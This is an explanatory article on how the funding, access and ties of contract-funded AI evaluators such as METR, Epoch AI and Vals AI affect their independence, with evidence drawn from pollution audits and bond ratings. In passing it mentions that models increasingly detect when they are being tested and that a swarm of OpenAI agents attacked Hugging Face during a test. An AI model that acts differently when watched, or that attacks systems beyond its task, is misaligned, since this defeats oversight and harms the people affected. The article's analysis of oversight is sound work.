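# Independence and client influence in contract-funded AI evaluation organisations

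## Contract-funded AI evaluators and what independence means

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside an AI developer that assesses the developer or its systems. Some evaluators are funded mainly by donations. Contract-funded evaluators earn a material part of their income from contracts with AI companies, governments or both. An evaluator can test public products without the developer's help, but it needs the developer's consent to test a model before release or to see how the model was trained. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has pushed for legislation on outside verification, put the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide.

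### What an evaluation is, and who does what in it

In the simplest case, an evaluator gives an AI system a series of questions or staged situations and analyses the responses. Some evaluations measure what the system can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Others test for bad behaviour, such as lying or taking actions nobody asked for. A few examine the company's safety procedures rather than the model. The developer can then add safeguards, test again, or postpone the release.

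People in the field use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, but the difference affects what an evaluator can be blamed for. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, defines evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation behind it. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power a company used in training. An audit is a systematic examination by a qualified party that ends in an assurance that the stated information is accurate or that the company meets the standard. An evaluation can end with a number and give no such assurance.

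Test results need a lot of interpretation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to learn anything from a test beyond its specific setting. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested. Evaluators therefore have to judge which tasks to set, how hard to push the model and how to word a weak result. Client influence, meaning any effect of a client's interests on what an evaluator studies, finds or publishes, can enter into each of these judgements even if nobody falsifies anything and the client never asks for it.

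Every evaluation involves five roles: commissioning it (deciding that it will happen and what it will test), paying for it, granting access to the system, running the tests, and publishing the results. In a restaurant inspection, the city decides on the visit, sends its own inspector and posts the grade, while the restaurant only provides access. AI developers often hold several of the roles. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes an arrangement in which the US government's AI Safety Institute and Scale AI, a commercial company, develop test methods together and Scale runs the tests. The developer chooses whether its system is tested and whether the institute sees the results.

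### The kinds of evaluator

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the best-known nonprofit that refuses company fees. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most capable systems. METR states that it runs on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and turns down gifts from employees of the leading ones. A contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income, too little to make METR contract-funded in the sense used here. The UK government's AI Security Institute also funds METR. METR does accept large amounts of free model use from AI companies.

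Scale AI is an example of a specialist firm that sells testing. Its announcement pitches the service to developers partly as a way to improve a model's performance before deployment, which is reasonable to sell but different from oversight. Consulting firms entered the field later, from less closely related work. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced an evaluation partnership with Accenture. NPR reported that Accenture already had a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses.

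Government institutes fund their own testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit it and its US counterpart with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. But developers take part voluntarily, so a government tester can also lose access. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which joins the institutes of nine countries and the European Union, presents third-party evaluators as crucial to "supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI". UK AISI uses much the same language about the network's guidance for evaluators. A government that wants its businesses to adopt AI is a client that prefers favourable results.

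Developers' own teams, such as Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's systems to find faults, are not third-party evaluators, but they do the core of the evaluation work. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of developers, internal teams typically assess both a model's capabilities and its safeguards, and outsiders confirm or supplement their findings where the developer thinks it appropriate. Internal teams have the most access but the least freedom. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule.

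### Four parts of independence

"Independent" can mean at least four things about an evaluator, and it helps to keep them apart.

- Financial independence: the evaluator's income does not depend on the goodwill of the company it assesses, and no fee, shareholding or bonus varies with the findings.
- Operational independence: the evaluator chooses its own questions and methods, and has enough access, time and computing power to carry them out.
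- Editorial independence: the evaluator has editorial control, the power to decide what the report says and whether to publish it. A redaction right, which lets a company remove specified kinds of information from a report, cuts into this.
- Personal independence: the people doing the work have no shares, job offers, recent employment or close relationships that connect them to the company.

METR's disclosures show that an evaluator can have one part of independence and lack another. It takes no fees, so it is financially independent in the ordinary sense. But according to NPR, METR has acknowledged that it works out of a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. METR also wrote that free computing and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms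 with the companies. Some of these ties are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on AI evaluation for the British government, pointed out that people with the right expertise will usually have met during their careers.

Evaluators have tried to define how much independence is enough. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators. In December 2025 the forum issued AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Its later open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets minimum requirements for evaluators who work inside companies: no ownership or governance by a leading AI company, no other significant commercial business with one, no payment or reward contingent on findings, and full editorial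 control. An evaluator that charges the company a flat fee can meet all of these conditions. It is harder to say whether the hope of a second contract counts as a reward contingent on findings, and most of the disagreement about fees is over this question.

Accountants have long distinguished independence in fact from independence in appearance. An evaluator is independent in fact if its judgement is free of the client's interests, and in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew about all its ties would have no reason to doubt that. Nobody can inspect a state of mind, so rules mostly address appearance. They ban some ties and require disclosure of others, though disclosure doesn't remove a tie.

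Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1 on this ground with an invented case. A brother and sister start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister and sets up an evaluator with a grant from the father's charity. While he is assessing the company, she offers him a far better-paid job there. Bak-Coleman argues that the standard overlooks pending job offers, treats family ties too leniently and cannot address an evaluator's wish to be invited back. The case tests the rules and is not evidence that any real evaluator has behaved this way. It does show why the appearance of independence matters separately, because readers could not know that the brother's report was honest even if it was.

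### From informal pilots to embedded evaluators

Outside testing of leading models began with financial independence but little independence of any other kind. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split off. The testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further to bring out hidden abilities), and they never had the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI acknowledged both limits in its system card, a developer's report on the tests run on a model around its release, but many readers still mistook the testing for an audit.

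On 30 May 2024 METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, because the work consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations. Confidentiality agreements covered all of it, METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the findings to inform a decision about release. Six days earlier, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) had made that broader complaint. METR deserves credit for playing down its own role. The episode also shows that a mention in a system card can make a release appear to have outside approval that the evaluator never gave.

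That autumn, at a workshop of academics, companies and officials, the evaluator Rumman Chowdhury said that normally "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", as recorded in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). Outside tests then became a regular but uneven feature of system cards. Brundage and colleagues, in a survey of the field as of December 2025, found that the cards often cited third-party findings but sometimes omitted the methods or even the evaluator's name. Most evaluators had the same access as the public, and confidential contracts written case by case governed the rest. The paper singled out METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as one of the first real audits, though at the lowest of the paper's four levels of assurance. Three of the paper's authors list METR as their affiliation,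 so the survey is partly the field's assessment of itself.

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, with a government agency able to block dangerous models, The Decoder reported. He went further in September, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Embedded evaluators are third-party staff who work inside a developer with access to some of its internal systems and employees. Under Amodei's plan, they would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported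 the pledge on 12 September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same at his company, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Embedding evaluators in AI companies would greatly strengthen their operational independence. Amodei says, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, that embedded staff can check a company's conduct "at the level of nuts and bolts". He cites the supervisors that regulators place inside banks as a precedent, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. A bank supervisor answers to the state and the bank cannot choose another, whereas an evaluator under a voluntary pledge is there because the company invited it. Amodei does also ask governments to make the practice compulsory. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the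 Frontier, Part 2*, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the White House obtained a looser voluntary promise of outside evaluation from six companies later that month, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both started embedded work by November. Thezvi thinks OpenAI's version falls short of Altman's promise.

### Two claims to test

Critics make two charges against this arrangement. The first is that the questions, findings or tone of contract-funded work drift toward what funders and access providers prefer. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assembly member who wrote two bills on AI auditors, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". This is second-hand, and she names no evaluator and gives no example of an omitted finding. It is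 decent evidence of a motive but little evidence of the effect's size. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) add in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that research on financial auditing shows such incentives tilting findings toward management. That makes the charge plausible for AI but does not establish it.

Comparisons would provide better evidence on whether clients influence evaluators. The claim that they do gains support if a paid evaluator reports milder results than an unpaid one that tested the same model with the same access, if evaluators soften drafts before publication for reasons other than correcting errors or protecting confidential information, or if they lose work after damaging reports. It loses support if contract-funded evaluators publish findings that harm a client's interests, such as by delaying a launch, and the client hires them again. Published reports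 are hard to interpret for two reasons. A developer may choose agreeable evaluators from the start, so their reports may look soft even though the evaluators haven't changed their behaviour. A mild report may also be accurate because the developer fixed the problem after hearing about it privately.

The other charge is depoliticisation, which means treating a contested public choice as a technical matter for experts to settle. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's essay by asking who should set the pace of AI development and whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. An evaluator who checks whether a company kept its own safety commitments does not answer these questions, and can make them look settled.

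Measuring a model's abilities does not in itself depoliticise decisions about AI. Evidence that contract-funded evaluators do depoliticise them would include a report that moves from "the model stays below this threshold" to "the release is acceptable" when the company set the threshold, or an evaluator that drops subjects such as jobs or corporate power once it takes on contracts. Evidence against this would include reports that state a finding and openly leave the decision to a legislature, or paid work on those contested subjects.

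Fees may also not be the main reason evaluators study a narrow set of risks. Brundage and colleagues, many of whom work at universities, think tanks and nonprofits, leave economic transformation and the gradual loss of human skills out of their audit design, though they say they do not oppose auditing such risks. If donation-funded and fee-charging evaluators confine themselves to the same questions, the training and interests of the people who enter the field probably explain more of the narrowness than the contracts do.

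## Who pays for AI evaluations

Developers pay for most of the evaluations they report, because their own staff run them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study of 75 public system cards, identified the organisation that ran each evaluation the cards cited and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 by outsiders, or a little over two per card. The same few outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some take money from the developers they help to assess.

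Outside evaluators get their own funding from a small group of foundations, companies and governments. The study found this funding significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. But it would be concentrated even if no funder wanted anything in return, because few organisations can test an unreleased model and few foundations specialise in AI safety. The concentration matters in practice because an evaluator that falls out with one funder has few others to approach.

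The study could count only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it misses confidential fees. Brundage and colleagues found that developers sometimes leave evaluators unnamed in system cards, and the study would miss those evaluators' funders too. Even METR, which publishes a good deal about its finances, keeps some of this information private. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy that sorts subjects, including funding and relationships with AI companies, into six levels of secrecy. Foundations tend to publish their grants, while companies often keep their contracts confidential. The study therefore probably understates company money more than it understates philanthropy.

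### Fees and venture investment

A client that pays for an evaluation can choose not to hire the evaluator again. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded work but thinks that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

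LMArena depends on fees more openly than most evaluation organisations. It runs a website where members of the public compare the answers of different models, and in September 2025 it began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. LMArena (2026) reports that its sales had reached an annual rate of more than $30 million by December, and lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models. This rate projects recent use over a whole year, so it could fall within weeks if customers used the service less.

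Vals AI, another commercial evaluator, tests how well models do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. In *Series A*, its chief executive, Rayan Krishnan (2026), wrote that revenue had grown to eight times its total for 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had all cited its results in their model cards. He gave no dollar figure, so the growth may have started from a very small base. He also didn't say how much of the revenue came from AI developers and how much from businesses choosing among their models. That split would tell us a lot about the company's incentives, because a bank choosing a model wants an accurate score, while the model's developer would prefer a high one.

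LMArena and Vals AI also have venture investors. LMArena raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Vals AI raised $40 million in August at a valuation of $400 million. Andreessen Horowitz led the Vals AI round and also invested in LMArena. Investors can't normally take their money back if they dislike a finding, but they can refuse to fund the next round. The money lets an evaluator survive the loss of any one client for a while. But an evaluator can only justify such a high valuation by winning many more clients, so it has a strong reason to be easy to work with.

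Investors may also care about the scores. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes funders as allocating capital based partly on benchmark scores, alongside market adoption, media sentiment and incident history. A fund that owned part of both an evaluator and a developer could therefore gain from a good result through both holdings. This is a reason to ask evaluators who their investors are and what else those investors own, and to ask the same about their donors.

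### Government contracts, grants and donations

Government contracts seem to be a minor source of money for the nonprofits, and METR could lose its contract with the European AI Office without much financial harm. That contract pays for advice on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI, not for an evaluation of a particular model. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and builds tests to measure it, has advised the same office and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. An agency can let such a contract lapse because its budget shrinks or its ministers change, regardless of what the evaluator found.

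Grants matter far more. A foundation rarely reclaims a grant it has already paid, so its power lies in the decision to renew. How much power that is depends on how many other funders the evaluator has. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker. The dollar amounts on that page, which go back to 2022, add up to about $50 million, and Coefficient Giving gave about $48 million of it. (The page leaves out gifts under $70,000 and gives no amount for one grant from Schmidt Sciences.)

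Epoch AI also sells work to AI companies. It has built or checked tests for OpenAI and evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI. It aims to charge at least industry consulting rates, and uses the profits mainly to subsidise its public research. Before accepting a project, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable. Epoch AI has so much grant money that it could probably afford to lose OpenAI as a client, but it would have much more trouble replacing the funding from Coefficient Giving.

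METR names a longer list of donors, including the Sijbrandij Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, wealthy individuals, and funds that pool many people's gifts. METR says it doesn't sell evaluations, and its 2024 tax filing, summarised in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, supports this for at least that year. It took in $13.6 million, 99.7% of it from contributions and none from services. It spent $8.2 million and ended the year with net assets of $5.4 million, enough for about eight months at that rate of spending.

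About half of METR's spending in 2024 went on staff pay. Barnes, METR's chief executive, wrote in a fundraising post that METR has to compete with the leading AI developers for staff. Rising salaries at those companies therefore make METR more dependent on large donors, even though the companies pay it nothing.

A single donor programme can dominate the budget of an organisation this size. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a collaborative funding initiative for METR's part of a joint project with the research organisation RAND. That is more than the total contributions METR reported for 2024. METR was still seeking funds in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) and estimated that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

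METR then announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in six months, a figure Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) also reports. CNBC compares this with the $13.6 million from 2024, but the comparison exaggerates METR's growth because the 2024 figure is one year's recorded contributions, while the $71 million consists of commitments, which donors may pay over several years. For the same reason, Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* is unjustified in doubling the figure in a heading to get an annual income of $142 million. METR is clearly much better funded than it was, but whether it is also less dependent depends on how many donors made the commitments and how large the largest commitment is.

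Grant income can also be uneven. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a Substack article, Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while it spent $2.9 million. The article presents this as a loss of donor funding, but accounting may explain the fall. American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as revenue in its first year, so a year with almost no revenue can follow a large grant even if no donor has withdrawn. Redwood still had to pay its staff from savings until more money came.

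Rules about who may donate can remove some conflicts of interest. METR now bans gifts from employees of the leading AI companies, but its earlier rule was looser. Barnes wrote in her fundraising post that METR was open to donations from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Many of those employees own shares in their employer, so the ban removes a fairly direct link between a company's success and METR's budget.

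### Free computing credits

METR has accepted free use of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. This comes as tokens, the small units of text that developers use to measure and bill model use. METR doesn't put a dollar value on these tokens, and the public summary of its tax filing has no line for them, so outsiders can't tell whether they are worth a little or a lot compared with METR's cash income.

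METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. According to Barnes, several developers provide free access for research even when METR isn't evaluating one of their models. This gives developers more leverage than credits for a single test would, because a developer could quickly disrupt METR's daily work by cutting off access, whereas a foundation that loses interest usually lets its grant run out.

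Donors could pay for the computing instead. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 specifically for compute. With a grant like that, an evaluator can pay the standard price to use any model sold to the public. But METR would still need the companies' goodwill for its pre-release work.

### Donors who own shares in AI companies

An evaluator can refuse a company's money and still have donors who gain when the company does. This became a public dispute in September 2026, when the Substack writer Kevin Bass (2026) claimed on X that METR depends financially on Anthropic's success, two days after Amodei proposed METR as an embedded evaluator. Bass said that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares into the Good Ventures Foundation. He valued the shares at more than $7.7 billion, said they made up most of the foundation's portfolio, and called the foundation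 the overwhelming funder of a network that includes METR. He concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". Protos reported that the post drew nearly 5 million views, but said it had not verified the claim.

Parts of the claim are right. Moskovitz wrote, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." For the size of the holding, Protos cites Forbes, which reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved the stake into an unnamed nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and estimated its value at $500 million that November. Forbes later put the stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic. At the $965 billion valuation of May 2026, 0.8% comes to $7.7 billion, so Bass's figure is the top of a range. His figure is also out of date, because Anthropic has gone public (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

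Bass's statement that the shares make up most of the foundation's portfolio has less support. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets. It lists hundreds of public stocks by name but groups private investments under general headings and doesn't name Anthropic, so it neither confirms the claim nor rules it out.

The claim is weakest when applied to METR. METR's list of supporters names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker whose founding partner is Good Ventures. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, replied to Bass that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation, which is legally separate from Good Ventures. But METR's list is incomplete, and it includes pooled funds without identifying their original donors. Some of Moskovitz's money may well have reached METR, though that would still be very different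 from METR being on Anthropic's payroll.

Epoch AI fits Bass's description better than METR does, because nearly all the grant money Epoch AI itemises comes from Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, and argues that any gains would give it more money when its work matters most. This is a reasonable hedge for a research group, but Epoch AI also publishes measurements of AI progress, so the investments create a conflict of interest that readers should know about. Epoch AI does disclose this conflict.

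David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. According to The Straits Times, METR replied that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. This addresses direct payment but not Sacks's point about investors, since a foundation can own a large stake in Anthropic without being an AI company or an executive of one.

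Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a more careful version of the argument in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. He mapped the connections between AI companies, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. He found that billionaires invest in the companies and also fund the charities behind the evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He used AI extensively to build the map and asks readers to report mistakes, so any single connection needs checking. The general pattern is plausible, and Epoch AI's own list of funders is consistent with it.

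METR's conflict policy requires staff ties to be judged partly by how they appear, and Bak-Coleman thinks the same test should cover its funders. He asks how people would feel about environmental inspectors funded by charities tied to BP and Shell. Most people would probably trust those inspectors less. His comparison with a foundation funded by the tobacco company Philip Morris fits less well, because that money came from the company itself. The donors in this dispute are outside shareholders, who don't run Anthropic and may not want what its managers want.

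Bak-Coleman also anticipates the objection that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and he is right that this doesn't settle the matter. Moskovitz can't spend the shares on himself, but his foundation will have more to give away if Anthropic prospers, so organisations that hope for its grants also have some interest in Anthropic's success. Bak-Coleman's argument is about the funding structure and whether the public can trust it, and he doesn't claim that anyone changed a finding.

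Anthropic's share price could soften a METR report only if METR's donors owned a lot of the stock, a harsh report noticeably lowered its price, the donors gave METR less because of the loss, and METR's staff foresaw this and toned down what they wrote. Each step is possible, but the effect is likely to be much weaker than that of a fee, because a client who dislikes a report can hire someone else. A donor could affect METR more easily by preferring to fund some subjects over others, without considering share prices at all.

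Bass's theory also makes opposite predictions about METR's reports. He argues that METR can't risk disrupting Anthropic's growth, which should make its reports lenient, but also that fear of AI brings money and influence to the whole network, which should make them alarming. Either kind of report would count as confirmation, so METR's reports can't test the theory as he states it. A narrower claim, that donors' Anthropic shares affect METR's findings, could be tested by checking whether METR treats Anthropic more gently than it treats developers in which its donors own nothing, given similar models and similar access. Neither Bass nor Bak-Coleman makes that comparison.

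## How payment by the evaluated company can change findings

Researchers have barely begun to study how much a client's power to withhold further work changes what AI evaluators write. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on outside bodies that would verify AI systems, includes when, why and how evaluators can be swayed among the questions that still need study. But companies in other industries have paid their own assessors for decades, and researchers have measured the effects on pollution audits, bond ratings and drug trials.

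### The incentive step by step

Suppose an evaluator has found something embarrassing about a client's model. The client hasn't asked for any changes. The evaluator can report the finding plainly, or it can soften it by choosing vaguer words, adding caveats, moving the result to an appendix or skipping the follow-up test that might have made things look worse. Softening makes it more likely that the client will come back. It also creates some chance that outsiders will find out, which could cost the evaluator its other clients, its donors and its reputation. If the evaluator cared only about money, it would gain by softening whenever

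(extra chance of keeping the client) × (value of the client's future work) > (chance of exposure) × (loss from exposure)

In this example with invented numbers, a client pays an evaluator $2 million a year and might stay for five more years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the five payments are worth about $7.6 million today. The client has a 90% chance of staying after a favourable report and a 60% chance after an unfavourable one. Softening an unfavourable report into a favourable one therefore adds 30 percentage points to the chance of keeping the $7.6 million, an expected gain of about $2.3 million. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the loss from exposure must exceed about $23 million to deter the evaluator.

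The result depends heavily on the inputs, as these variations on the same example show.

| Illustrative case | Gain from softening | Loss needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | $2.3 million | $23 million |
| Chance of exposure is 50% | $2.3 million | $4.5 million |
| Chance of exposure is 2% | $2.3 million | $114 million |
| An unfavourable report lowers retention by only 5 points | $0.4 million | $3.8 million |
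| Client pays $200,000 a year | $0.2 million | $2.3 million |

These figures are revenue, but an evaluator would care about profit. If it keeps a fifth of its fees as profit, the gain and the loss needed to deter it both shrink to a fifth, so their ratio stays the same. In the main example, exposure has to cost the evaluator as much as losing three clients of this size. An evaluator with only one or two such clients can't lose that much, even if the scandal closes it down. Fear of exposure therefore protects the findings of a large, diversified firm better than those of a new one.

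Banning payments that depend on the findings doesn't remove the problem. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), citing the AI Evaluator Forum, recommends that evaluators avoid such payments. But the evaluator in the example charges a flat fee, and the whole $2.3 million comes from the hope of further work. Brundage and colleagues similarly note that auditors may believe future contracts or continued access depend on favourable findings. A long contract that the client can't cancel would reduce this pressure more than a ban would, at least until renewal approaches. An evaluator that expects a lawsuit over a harsh report has another reason to tone it down, so *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also recommends legal protection for evaluators.

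An evaluator that refuses fees faces the same inequality if it needs access to the company's models. Suppose a nonprofit charges nothing, but its donors give $2 million a year because it can test unreleased models. If a harsh report lowers its chance of regaining access from 90% to 60%, softening the report is again worth about $2.3 million to it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research showing that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe the models risk losing access. Access is also harder to replace than money from a client or donor, because only the developer can provide its unreleased models.

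The inequality leaves out honesty. Many evaluators wouldn't falsify a finding for any sum, and some took the job because they worry about AI. But it also leaves out self-deception, which makes the problem worse. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, writing about accountants, suggested that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Fear of exposure doesn't restrain an evaluator who has sincerely come to think a worrying result was a fluke, because it only affects people who know they are softening a finding.

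### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on client-paid assessors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator that changed how auditors were assigned and paid (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants in the study hired private audit firms, which were supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report to the regulator. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports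 were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The study covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

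- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks existed but not when they would happen.
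- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings differed most from the back-checks got 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants under the old system. This let the researchers compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the plants.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings across all pollutants as being within the legal limit. For dust from boiler chimneys, they reported 93% of plants as within the limit and 73% as in a narrow band just below it. In the back-checks, only 19% of plants were in that band and 59% were over the limit.

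Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued. Auditors placed 39% of dust readings in the suspicious band, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. A firm's reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system, which helps rule out the explanation that the new system attracted better firms. A version of this comparison that also subtracts the back-check readings gives a result in the same direction, but that result is less precise and could be due to chance. The simplest explanation is that the same people reported differently when they had different incentives.

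Average pollution also fell in response to the accurate audits, by 0.21 standard deviations, or by 0.11 to 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator acted mainly on severe violations. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

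Each part of the reform changed a different term in the inequality. Under random assignment, a plant could no longer reward a lenient auditor by rehiring it. Back-checks made false readings more likely to be caught, and accuracy pay made each one cost the auditor money.

The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because the first three began together. Accuracy pay started a year later, and reported pollution under the new system then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests that accuracy pay had a separate effect, though the researchers didn't randomise its timing and something else could have changed. There is also tentative evidence that the back-checks had an effect, because firms became more accurate at plants under the old system after the colleges had checked one of their readings. The data can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment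 and the higher fee.

Duflo and colleagues think each part of the reform would have done less on its own. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could keep looking for lenient ones. If fees rose without any checks, auditors could keep the extra money or give some of it back to the plant. The experiment is therefore good evidence for combining pooled payment with assignment and checking, but weak evidence for pooled payment alone.

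It also has little bearing on self-deception. Many of these auditors seem to have invented numbers, which people do knowingly and can stop when it no longer pays. An AI evaluator who interprets an ambiguous result in the client's favour without realising it might not respond to a bonus in the same way.

### Bond ratings

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and a better grade lets the borrower pay less interest. Moody's began charging borrowers for ratings in 1970. Its rival S&P charged investors until July 1974, then began charging borrowers too. For about four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but only Moody's took the borrowers' money. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this period as a natural experiment, an unplanned situation that resembles a controlled trial.

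While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's ratings of the same bonds. After it switched to charging bond issuers, its ratings rose and the gap closed. A general improvement in the bond market can't easily explain the rise, because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout and didn't change who it charged in those years. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because the expected fees were higher or the issuer's credit was weaker.

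The average effect was modest, at about 20% of a rating category according to a 2011 summary of the research by Jiang and colleagues. That is equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The shift lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars. This could happen without anyone inventing data, and such a small average shift would be very hard to spot in any single rating.

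Higher ratings may also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) re-examined the same switches and found that agencies paid by issuers became better and quicker at predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors. It attributes this to the private information an agency gets from the issuer under a contract. On this view, S&P's old ratings were too low because it lacked this information. The pattern Jiang and colleagues found doesn't settle the dispute, since private information would probably help most with weak or complicated issuers, where the conflict of interest is also greatest.

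Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms with a longer history at a rating agency had better ratings than comparable firms but did not default less often. This suggests that the agencies had not simply learned that these firms were safer. The benefit was larger for firms with more reason to pressure the agency or to manipulate the information they gave it. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for these firms' bonds than the ratings would suggest.

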